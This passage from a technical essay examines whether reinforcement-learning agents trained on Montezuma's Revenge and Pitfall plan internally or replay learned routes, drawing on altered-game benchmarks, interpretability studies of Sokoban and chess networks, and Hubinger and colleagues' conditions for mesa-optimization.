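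Removing a component also shows only whether one trained system needs it, not whether a network could learn to do without it. Robustified networks play the same games without a list of cells. Guo and colleagues reduced the reliance on stored routes in a grid world with 12 training mazes, where a stored route might not fit the current episode's maze. They trained a second network to propose a series of nearby goals for the first network to reach. This worked in some of six mazes that neither network had seen. The second network took over giving directions, but the result doesn't show whether it compared possible routes or had learned which goals usually work in such mazes.

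## Whether the trained policies plan or repeat a learned route

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall have the same map every time, so researchers can't tell from a high score in either whether a network plans. They have to test the agent by disturbing its actions, letting it play past the route it was trained on, or altering the game. Only an altered game could distinguish a learned route from internal planning, and none of the main studies of altered Atari games covers the agents discussed here.

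### Noise in the actions

Memorisation was a known problem in Atari research before these agents existed. Machado and colleagues recount that in 2015 the Brute, which replays the best history it has recorded, beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In the same year, Hausknecht and Stone added several kinds of mild randomness to the games and tested networks produced by HyperNEAT, an evolutionary method. Networks evolved in the deterministic games did much worse with the noise. Networks evolved with some noise scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust when conditions varied. The same method produced both groups, so their training conditions are enough to explain the difference.

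The agent that Salimans and Chen trained from one demonstration was similarly fragile. Its score fell from 74,500 to an average of about 10,000 under sticky actions. When the researchers instead replaced 1% of its actions with random ones, it averaged 8,400. But when the game started with up to 30 idle steps, the agent still scored at least the demonstrator's 71,500 points in most games.

Sticky actions usually delay a command only briefly. On each frame, the game has an independent 25% chance of repeating the previous command, and an agent typically holds each command for four frames. A new command starts at least one frame late 25% of the time, but it is ignored for all four frames only about 0.4% of the time ($0.25^4$). Most delays last one frame, or a sixtieth of a second. The agent lost most of its score because of delays this short, so its play must have depended on precise timing.

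Even so, the agent wasn't replaying a fixed list of button presses. Its 12-minute game contains about 10,800 decisions, one every four frames, so the 1% test would insert about a hundred random actions into a full game, each lasting four decisions, or about a quarter of a second. The agent earned 11% of its usual score. If points came at a steady rate, it got through roughly a dozen of these interruptions before the game ended. A fixed list would probably have failed after the first few. The test with idle steps also suggests this, because a delay at the start changes where the skull is when Joe reaches it. A policy that watches the screen can wait for the skull and then continue as usual. It has to recover from that delay only once, whereas sticky actions can spoil every jump.

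Go-Explore's and GowU's final networks trained with sticky actions and got their high scores under the same condition, so they can't be fixed sequences either. But a learned route can also work despite this noise. For example, a table could divide the path to the first key into 100 positions, list 20 possible positions of the skull for each, and store one action for each of the 2,000 combinations. When the game delays a jump, Joe ends up in a neighbouring entry, which also has an action. Training with noise visits these neighbouring entries often enough to fill them with good actions, but many stay badly filled without it, which may be what went wrong for Salimans and Chen's agent. A network generalises between similar screens and doesn't need a literal table, but like the table, it doesn't have to work out where a jump leads.

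The drop in the score of Salimans and Chen's agent is weak evidence against planning. A planner could choose new actions from wherever a late jump left it, so it should lose fewer points than an agent that had learned a narrow route. But a planner that expected every command to take effect at once would also mistime its jumps. Salimans and Chen report anecdotally that such disturbances also reduce human players' scores significantly, though by less than the agent's.

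### Playing past the recorded route

Another possible sign of planning is that a policy continues to do well after its training route ends. The most extreme case is the Go-Explore network that often passed 40 million points once Ecoffet and colleagues removed the usual time limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. It played for 12.5 million frames, about 31 times that limit.

The later levels presumably repeat the third. Networks of this kind averaged 1.73 million points within the time limit, or about 4.3 points per frame. During the longer run, the network scored 40 million points, or about 3.2 per frame. This is roughly three quarters of the normal rate, as we would expect if the network was repeating much the same route.

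The long run does show that the policy is reliable. The policy can't depend on counting the time since the game began, and small errors evidently don't build up until the agent gets lost. Each new level probably helps by returning Joe to a familiar starting point.

The long run would be evidence of planning only if the later levels required choices that the earlier ones did not. The second world that Garmulewicz and colleagues' agent reached comes closer to meeting this condition, but they did not test whether its rooms required anything beyond habits the agent had already learned.

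### Altered Atari games

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for changing Atari games while they run. The games' source code isn't available, so the tool overwrites bytes in the console's memory, such as those that hold a car's speed or an opponent's position. The researchers trained PPO agents on the original games for 10 million frames, then tested them on altered versions without further training. They also trained other agents directly on the altered versions and had a few people play both the original and altered games. The table shows average scores for five of the changes.

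| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
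| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Of these games, Ms. Pac-Man is the closest to finding a way through Montezuma's pyramid. Random play scored 135 points in the new maze. Agents trained there beat that score by 2,093 points, while agents trained in the old maze beat it by only 321, about 15% as much. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents "follow a remembered pattern" and have not learned to navigate. The result is consistent with agents repeating a learned route, and a few general habits would account for the 15% of the gain that carried over.

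The other failures have different explanations. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's position from the paddle. When the paddle stops moving, the agent loses this cue, and a planner that relied on it would also miss the ball. The zero in Kangaroo is even less informative, because agents trained on the safer version scored zero too. In the original game, the agents earn points mainly by punching monkeys and seldom try to reach the baby kangaroo at the top. Removing the monkeys takes away the agents' main source of points, whether or not the agents plan.

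Ten million frames is a short training run for Atari, so these agents may have been weak. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of agents that had trained for 200 million frames, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which uses a larger network. It also reports a study with 128 people on 15 games, with one altered version of each. Most of the changes made the games easier. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each.

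People did better on 13 of the altered games. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes, their average score rose from 1,373 to 7,540 once the floes stood still in a row. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard agents generally lost more. All these agents had trained with sticky actions, so an agent can learn to tolerate noisy controls and still fail when the game becomes easier. The noise tests therefore provide little evidence of how Go-Explore's networks would perform in a changed room.

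Poor vision might cause the failures, since even a harmless change produces unfamiliar images. Blüml and colleagues tested this with agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw screen. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most rule changes still hurt them, so poor vision explains only some of the failures. One type of object-based agent, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on nine games. It does not simulate possible futures, so an agent can become more robust without planning.

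The human results also show why a drop in score doesn't prove that a player can't plan. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, the participants' average score fell from 997 to 674. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired, or had settled on a safe path through the old maze that didn't work in the new one. People can plan a path through a maze, but they may rely on a familiar one that has worked.

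Neither study reports how an agent from the earlier sections performs in an altered game. HackAtari includes some suitable changes to Montezuma's Revenge, such as shuffling which item is in which room and starting Joe at a random position within the room. But Delfosse and colleagues give no results for these changes, and the 15 games in the human study include neither Montezuma's Revenge nor Pitfall.

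The most recent benchmark comes closer but doesn't fill the gap. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games as new programs whose rules researchers can edit. They trained PPO agents on 15 games and found that most changes to the games lowered the agents' scores. One of the 15, Montezuma's Revenge, has 13 optional changes, such as removing the enemies, making the player's character jump higher or making the snakes move. None of them moves the key, and Pitfall isn't included.

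There is a further problem with using plain PPO on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers measure the effect of a change as

$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{original}}}{|A_{\text{original}}|}$$

where $A$ is the agent's advantage in each version of the game, meaning its score minus the score of random play. If an agent beats random play by 100 points in the original and by 40 after the change, the result is −0.6, a loss of 60%. If it does no better than random play in the original, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. An agent has to know a route before anyone can test what happens when the route changes, and standard algorithms struggle to learn one in this game. The agents that have learned one are the ones nobody has tested.

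My best guess would be that Go-Explore's and GowU's networks fail in the same way as the ordinary agents.

Both methods also use PPO. Training for billions more frames on the same map adds practice but no new layouts. This is an inference from other agents in other games, and a direct test would be much better.

### Moving the key

The first room of Montezuma's Revenge would be a good place for such a test. Joe normally goes down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, then jumps the skull and climbs a third ladder to the key. A researcher could move the key to the floor, a few steps from the foot of the second ladder on the side away from the skull, keep the weights fixed, and start each attempt at the top of the room.

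A policy that had learned only the route would turn towards the skull, jump it, climb the third ladder and arrive where the key used to be. It might still find the key by random deviation. If it turns the other way 2% of the time, and then has to choose correctly between two directions four more times with no preference for either, its chance of success is $0.02 \times 0.5^4$, or one in 800. If the old habit persists and each of the five correct choices has only a 2% chance, its chance of success is about one in 300 million. Success wouldn't improve the odds on the next attempt, because the weights don't change.

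A policy with reusable skills could do much better. If it had learned to walk towards any key in view, it would succeed on the first attempt. If it had ten skills, one of which led to the key, and chose among them at random, it would need about ten attempts on average. An internal planner should also succeed on the first attempt if it can predict that touching the key will work in the new place.

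Moving the key can therefore expose a learned route, but it can't distinguish a planner from a policy that walks towards keys. Telling those two apart requires a choice whose consequences appear only later. The researcher could leave the key in its usual place and provide two ladders to the floor, one of them broken near the bottom. Both would be fully visible, but Joe would have to choose before he got near the gap. A planner could predict the result of climbing down each ladder and reject the broken one, while a policy that simply climbs down ladders would choose without regard to the gap.

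| Policy | Key moved, in plain view | Familiar ladder broken, another intact |
|---|---|---|
| Learned route | Hundreds of attempts or far more | Takes the broken ladder almost every time |
| Reusable skills | One attempt if a skill leads to visible keys, about ten if it picks among ten skills at random | About two attempts if it picks a ladder at random |
| Internal planner with accurate predictions | One attempt | One attempt |

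These numbers are illustrative, not measured. One success with the ladders would prove little, since a random choice is right half the time. The researcher would need perhaps ten different rooms, with the intact ladder in the familiar place in half of them, and would count only first attempts. A policy that guessed would have about a one in a thousand chance ($1/2^{10}$) of getting all ten right. A policy that always used the familiar ladder, or always avoided it, would get only half the rooms right.

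Failure would be harder to interpret, because the new ladder might disrupt the network's image processing, or a network that plans might not have learned what a broken ladder does. One control is to add a harmless decoration of about the same size and see whether the network still reaches the key. Another is to train a new copy of the network in the altered rooms, as Delfosse and colleagues did in HackAtari, to check that it can learn to solve them at all.

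If someone found the bytes that store the key's position, HackAtari would be the easier tool for testing a moved key, because it works with the original emulator and could run an existing Go-Explore network directly. It may not be able to move ladders. In Kangaroo, for example, their positions aren't stored in the memory it edits. JAXtari can move Kangaroo's ladders, and a researcher could add a similar change for Montezuma's Revenge, but according to the JAXtari paper, policies don't transfer directly between separately written versions of a game. The researcher would first have to train the agent again inside JAXtari, including the search for a route.

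## Whether networks trained without a planner learn to plan

Altering a game shows whether an agent copes with the change, but researchers have to examine the network's activations to find out what it computed. They have done this most thoroughly for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It was trained with model-free reinforcement learning and given no planner, yet it appears to have learned to plan. Such training can therefore produce internal planning, but this may not carry over to Montezuma's Revenge, which has only one map, because the Sokoban network trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles.

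### A network with time to think

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a family of networks called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. A DRC network's memory is a stack of grids laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update changes a square's numbers based on their current values, those of neighbouring squares, and a summary of the whole board. The version that later studies examined has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, for nine successive updates. It keeps its memory between moves.

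Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. Their network solved 99% of puzzles it had not trained on, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent with a built-in model for simulating moves. To test the effect of time, the researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle while the network kept updating its memory. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

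A network that only retrieves a learned response shouldn't need the extra time. But the gain could also arise because the network's memory takes a few steps to fill, so the evidence for planning was suggestive at best.

### Future moves in the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

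They searched for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict some fact from a network's activations. For each possible answer $k$, a probe computes

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is a list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights learned from examples. The answer with the highest $l_k$ wins. A probe this simple can't work out much by itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the work.

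For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The simplest probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, and they did far better than probes that received only the contents of that square on the board. The layer's numbers for each square therefore included information about the rest of the puzzle, though this alone doesn't show that the network uses it.

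The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths change during the first moves of a puzzle. In one example, the arrows traced a direct but impossible route, then switched to a longer one that worked. In another, the network changed which target it would use for a box. Several paths grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The researchers compare this to parallel bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the paths meet. They base the comparison on examples rather than a measurement, but they did measure the effect of extra time. Across 1,000 episodes in which the agent stood still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately as the network made 15 extra passes through its layers.

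The next step was to change the plan and see whether the agent followed. The researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added a probe's own weights to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers added the weights for "never" on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 puzzles of each kind, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

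| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Path of a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, so part of the effect on the agent's own path may come from any disturbance that diverts it from the short route. The most convincing result is for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

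Bush and colleagues also found a correlation between the network's plans and its benefit from extra time. They saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better a copy's activations predicted future moves, the more additional puzzles it tended to solve after standing still for five steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

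### Whether the network compares routes

A network could hold a plan without having searched for one, for instance by recalling it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

They found strong evidence of a plan. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also tested interventions on difficult standard puzzles instead of handmade ones. When they changed the predicted direction of a box, the agent pushed it that way 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a success in any of the three alternative directions. For the agent's own steps, the corresponding figures were 7% and 21%, far below what Bush and colleagues found in their handmade puzzles.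 The network seems to plan mainly the movements of the boxes.

The agent also sometimes "paces", walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the decoded plan improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The most likely explanation is that training rewarded behaviour that gave the network more time to compute before an irreversible push.

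However, the researchers found no sign of search and concluded with low confidence that the network did none. They could not find a representation of each plan's value. The network also did not need more thinking time on the puzzles where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

A later paper from the same group, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, changes this picture. Here the researchers read the plan directly from the network's memory, without probes. They sorted its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and found that 59 represent paths. In most of these "path channels", a high value on a square means that the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction from there. By examining the weights that connect the channels, the researchers worked out how paths form:

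1. The network activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent, which creates short pieces of path.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
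4. Where two paths would push a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In a puzzle with two equally good routes, both were active in the network at first. One became slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two steps. When the connections between the two directions were cut, both routes stayed active. The network had therefore represented a route that it later dropped, and this kind of evidence distinguishes internal planning from a learned route.

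Performance also depends on the path channels. Erasing what they had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

This is a crude comparison of possible futures. The network usually favors short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because it computes their lengths. But its weights encode where each push would lead, and it rejects routes that run into obstacles. That seems enough to count as internal planning, and Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. Their account is incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the channels and studied only one network in detail, though they found the main mechanisms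 in four others.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban might be unusual because the network can store a path on the board as a path in its memory, so chess is a useful comparison. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines its network with tree search. They turned off the search, so the network had to choose a move from the board position in a single pass.

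Researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They used activation patching to find which activations mattered. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its activations for one square into a run on the original position, and measured how much less the network favoured the right move.

The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares expected to have large effects, patching the most important square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe identified where that later move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

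Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output was a different move. The look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, but later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers steered the network against this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A study of an Atari agent would therefore have to show that any plan it finds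 determines the agent's actions.

Leela also differs from the Sokoban network because it learned from a planner. Its training targets came from a new tree search for each position in its training games. Each Go-Explore network instead learned from ten routes through the same map.

### Which conditions matter

The Sokoban network and Go-Explore's final network differ in several ways that could affect whether planning develops.

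| Condition | DRC in Sokoban | Go-Explore's network in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 900,000 | One map |
| What the network sees | The whole puzzle | One room at a time |
| Mistakes that can't be undone | Stuck boxes | Deaths, wasted keys |
| Computation per move | Nine updates of a grid-shaped memory | One pass through a small network |
| While the agent waits | Nothing else moves | Enemies keep moving |
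| Help with finding a solution | None | Ten recorded routes |

Irreversible mistakes are probably not the decisive difference, since both games have them. Spare computation helps, but the network doesn't need repeated passes for every move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC network without repeated passes, and in a ResNet, a deep network with no memory of earlier steps. However, Go-Explore's network has only a few layers, which leaves less room to extend a path piece by piece.

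The number of levels is the more likely explanation. A typical Sokoban training puzzle takes about 30 moves, so 900,000 puzzles contain about 27 million decisions, or about 21 for each of the network's 1.29 million weights. The network can hardly store a separate answer for every decision. A single map requires much less memory, even with random delays and moving enemies.

Guez and colleagues varied the number of training puzzles. With 10,000, their larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new puzzles than on the training ones, and a smaller DRC network's was 33.5 points lower. Network design and training variety therefore both affect how well a network generalises. But the researchers measured only success rates, so these results don't show whether the networks stopped planning when trained on fewer puzzles.

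CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, is closer in style to Montezuma's Revenge. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a harder version in which agents have to look for coins and sometimes retrace their steps. Agents overfitted to their training levels when they had fewer than around 4,000. *Understanding RL Vision* examines a network trained on CoinRun and proposes that networks become easier to interpret as their training levels become more diverse. Its evidence concerns what the network detects on the screen, not whether the network plans.

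No experiment seems to have varied the number of training levels and then looked for plans in the networks. A researcher could train separate DRC networks on one Sokoban puzzle, ten, a hundred and so on, and apply the same probes and interventions to each. Networks trained on few puzzles may need help to learn them at all. Guez and colleagues found that training on only 1,000 puzzles lowered success even on those puzzles, probably because a larger set contains more easy ones to start from. The backward algorithm could help, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge.

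### What researchers have examined in Atari agents

No published study appears to have looked for plans inside a network trained to play Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall, either. The closest work on these two games is *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019), which uses probes to test whether networks represent the current state of a game. It identifies 15 useful variables in the console's memory for Montezuma's Revenge and five for Pitfall. Its networks learned to represent screens, not to choose actions, and the probes did not predict future moves.

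*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) reports behaviour closer to planning in other games. Its agents were trained on 57 Atari games with an attention mechanism that shows which parts of the screen the network is using. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the attention moved along possible paths ahead of the player. When the attention met a ghost, the agent produced or took another path. This looks like a comparison of routes, but the study did not test whether changing the represented path would change where the agent went. A network might also check a corridor for ghosts without working out what would happen if the player went there.

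*Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, but its method learns a policy made of readable rules instead of explaining an existing network. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used probes and interventions on networks that simulate Breakout and Pong but don't play them.

### A study of Go-Explore's network

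A robustified Go-Explore policy would be a good subject for the missing study because it plays from the screen alone. A researcher would record its activations at every step over thousands of games with sticky actions, and label them with Joe's room, position, level and keys, read from the console's memory. Carlson notes a practical difficulty: the room and position update at different times while the screen is black between rooms.

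The probes should predict choices well before Joe makes them, such as which exit he will use next or which door he will spend a key on. On a fixed map, though, a probe can succeed even if the network has no plan. If Joe leaves a room by the right-hand exit on 95 of 100 visits, the probe can reach 95% accuracy just by recognising the room. The researcher would have to compare it with a second probe that receives only the current room, position, keys and enemies. Evidence of a plan would have to come from situations in which this second probe often fails. Sticky actions would create some of these situations, and the researcher could create others by restoring saved games and giving Joe keys that he wouldn't normally have there.

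The first room is convenient for an intervention. After taking the key, Joe has to go back the way he came before he can use it on one of two doors, so the right moves are the same for both doors during most of the trip. If a probe found that the network represents the right-hand door, the researcher would replace that representation with one of the left-hand door just after Joe picks up the key, and keep the replacement in place during the trip. If Joe immediately turned left, the activations probably encoded a joystick command. If he first went back the way he came and then went to the left-hand door, they would encode a destination. Random vectors of the same size would again serve as a comparison.

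Even if a network represents the door Joe will go to, it may not have searched among alternatives. To test for search, a researcher could check whether the network represents both doors before settling on one, then block the way to the preferred door and see whether the representation of the other strengthens before Joe gets there. The researcher could also freeze the game and feed the network the same screens repeatedly while its recurrent layer updates. If the probes' predictions improved, the network would be refining its plan. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence against planning, because the network never trained on a frozen game. GowU's network on Pitfall has no recurrent layer, so it would give the same output every time.

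| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Activations predict the route no better than the current situation does, and interventions change only the next move | A learned route, with the planning done during training |
| Changing a represented destination changes the later route, but there is no trace of alternatives | A stored plan that the network recalls, again with the search done during training |
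| The network represents several routes, rejects some because of where they lead, and follows the winner | Internal planning |

The researcher would have to study policy-based Go-Explore instead to test the view that planning requires machinery outside the network. If the network's activations predicted the route only as far as the goal the program set, and changed whenever that goal changed, the directions would be coming from the archive.

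The study looks feasible. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the paper by Bush and colleagues. The agents recovered 75.8% of the paper's findings on average, though they missed the bidirectional search. Other AI systems recovered less than 20%, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. This mistake would be more likely in Montezuma's Revenge, because Go-Explore's recurrent layer isn't laid out like the game's pyramid of rooms, so there is no obvious place to look for a path.

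If the probes found no plan, either the network had none or the probes missed it. To help tell which, the researcher could apply the same methods to a network with Go-Explore's design trained on many different maps, and to a DRC network trained on the original map. If the methods found plans only in the network trained on many maps, Go-Explore's network probably doesn't plan because it was trained on a fixed map. If they found plans only in the DRC network, the reason is probably the design of Go-Explore's network.

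## What the location of search means for mesa-optimization

Nobody has looked for plans inside Go-Explore's network, so any argument about whether it is a mesa-optimizer has to rely on how it was trained. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described conditions that should lead training to produce a mesa-optimizer. Judged by most of these conditions, a network that learns one map from ready-made routes has little need to search. However, one of their arguments gives a reason to expect search, and some networks that learned from the results of a search do look ahead.

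### Conditions for mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues assume that good performance takes a certain amount of optimization, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the weights, or the network can do it at run time by choosing among actions. Suppose an environment has $N$ variants that each need a completely different policy. Let $P$ be the optimization available in training, $x$ the amount the network does for itself in each variant, and $f(x)$ what training must spend to produce a network that can do it. Training spreads the rest of $P$ over all the variants, so each one receives

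$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the best use of $P$ is the $x$ that makes this sum largest.

Suppose each bit of search ability uses 100 bits of training that could otherwise go to tuning. With a single variant, the network loses 100 bits of tuning to gain one bit of search. With 900,000 variants, the number of puzzles in the Sokoban network's training set, the loss is about 0.0001 bits per variant, and the gain is still one bit in each. The gain exceeds the loss when there are more than 100 variants.

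The figure of 100 is invented, and it is hard to say how many variants a game has. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is vague. Montezuma's Revenge could count as one variant because it has one map, or as 72 because it has three levels of 24 rooms each. The rooms also share ladders, ropes and skulls, so what a network learns in one helps in the next, contrary to the model's assumption. The model explains why variety should matter, but nobody could use it to calculate whether a given network searches.

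The standard explanation for learned search is still input variety. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, also says that search can be better than memorizing when a model has to handle many different inputs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by keeping each system's task narrow, and a single Atari map is a very narrow task.

Their other conditions give a mixed picture for Go-Explore's final network:

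| Condition | Expected effect on mesa-optimization | Go-Explore's final network |
|---|---|---|
| Much more computation in training than in use | Discourages it | Billions of training frames, one pass through a small network per decision |
| Penalty on running time | Discourages it | No explicit penalty, but a fixed limit per decision |
| Memory between steps | Favours it | A recurrent layer |
| Pressure towards compact policies | Favours it | Unclear |
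| Search built into the system | Discourages it | None during play |

Memory helps a network search internally because it lets the network spread a long calculation over several steps. Built-in search reduces the benefit of a second search inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues are referring to programs such as Monte Carlo tree search that run alongside the network, whereas Go-Explore's search ends before the final network plays. Policy-based Go-Explore fits this condition better because its program still supplies the route during play.

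They also ask whether training can reach a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed planner may not improve the score. The backward algorithm probably makes a mesa-optimizer even harder to reach, because the network can always improve by learning suitable responses for the next short stretch of the route.

### Compression and the single maze

However, a network trained on one fixed map could still learn to plan, because training tends to favour simple functions, and a general method for finding routes can be simpler than a long list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one.

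The example doesn't transfer well to Montezuma's Revenge. In the maze task, the network receives the whole maze as input, but the game's screen shows only one room at a time. A planner could find a path across that room, but to plan a route through the pyramid it would also need a map of the other rooms in its weights or memory, which reduces the saving.

The route is also fairly short. A 12-minute game has about 10,800 decisions, and recording which of 18 joystick actions was chosen takes about 4.2 bits each time, so the full list is roughly 45,000 bits, or under 6 kilobytes. A policy that handles delays and moving skulls has to store more than that. Still, a network with a million weights has more than 20 weights for every bit of the list, so lack of space would hardly force it to compress the route.

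*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, disputes the compression argument more generally. It argues that short programs often search because the people who write them care about length and not running time. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, so any part of the network used to evaluate candidate plans can't be used to improve its direct response. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomized mazes, and this exception would cover Sokoban. A reply below the essay objects that efficient search evaluates few candidates and relies mostly on general rules of thumb, so it may need much less computation than the essay assumes. The Sokoban network's method of extending several paths at once seems to be a search of this kind.

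### Whether external search removes the need for internal search

Nobody seems to have published the following argument in this form, but it follows naturally from Go-Explore's design:

1. Training rewards a network's outputs and not the computation behind them.
2. The search program supplies the route.
3. On a fixed map, a learned route is enough for a high score.
4. Therefore nothing in training selects for search inside the network.

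The first premise is nearly right. Hubinger and colleagues say that training selects networks mainly by performance, and that any selection on internal structure, such as a penalty on large weights, is very coarse. But this means that training doesn't penalize planning that leads to the same actions.

The second premise holds for Go-Explore on Atari and mostly for GowU. Mhammedi and Cohan split each of GowU's Atari routes into ten segments at points where the search earned a reward, and train on all the segments at once, so the network learns from many short problems instead of one long one. The premise fails for their robot hand, where training keeps the positions of the ball and target fixed until the starting point has moved back to the beginning of the task, and then varies both. From then on, the network trains on arrangements for which no program has found a route.

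The third premise also holds, as the table that learned the cliff walk showed. The single-maze example suggests that training might produce a planner even where a route would be enough, which is consistent with the premise.

The conclusion is therefore too strong. The premises support only the claim that little in training selects for internal search. A network could still contain a planner that it didn't need during training.

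It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the search program. In Hubinger and colleagues' model, a program that finds routes during training adds to $P$, the optimization available in training. But with one map, using 100 bits of optimization to gain one bit of search ability is not worthwhile, however large $P$ is. With 900,000 maps, it still is. On this model, the fixed map discourages internal search, while the search program makes no difference, or even makes internal search more likely if training would otherwise have too little optimization to produce a planner.

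The model assumes that more optimization always improves performance. But if the supplied route already scores near the maximum, a network that plans can improve little on it, so the search program weakens the pressure toward planning. This may be true in Pitfall, where GowU's networks score close to the maximum. In Montezuma's Revenge, they score far less than the networks trained by Go-Explore with game knowledge, so a network that planned better routes could still score much higher.

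A researcher could separate the two effects by training two copies of the Sokoban network on the same 900,000 puzzles, one from reward alone and the other with the backward algorithm, using solutions from a solver program. If the second copy showed weaker signs of planning, that would mean external search reduces the pressure by itself. Both copies would probably plan, because the solution to one puzzle doesn't solve the next.

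### Models trained on the products of search

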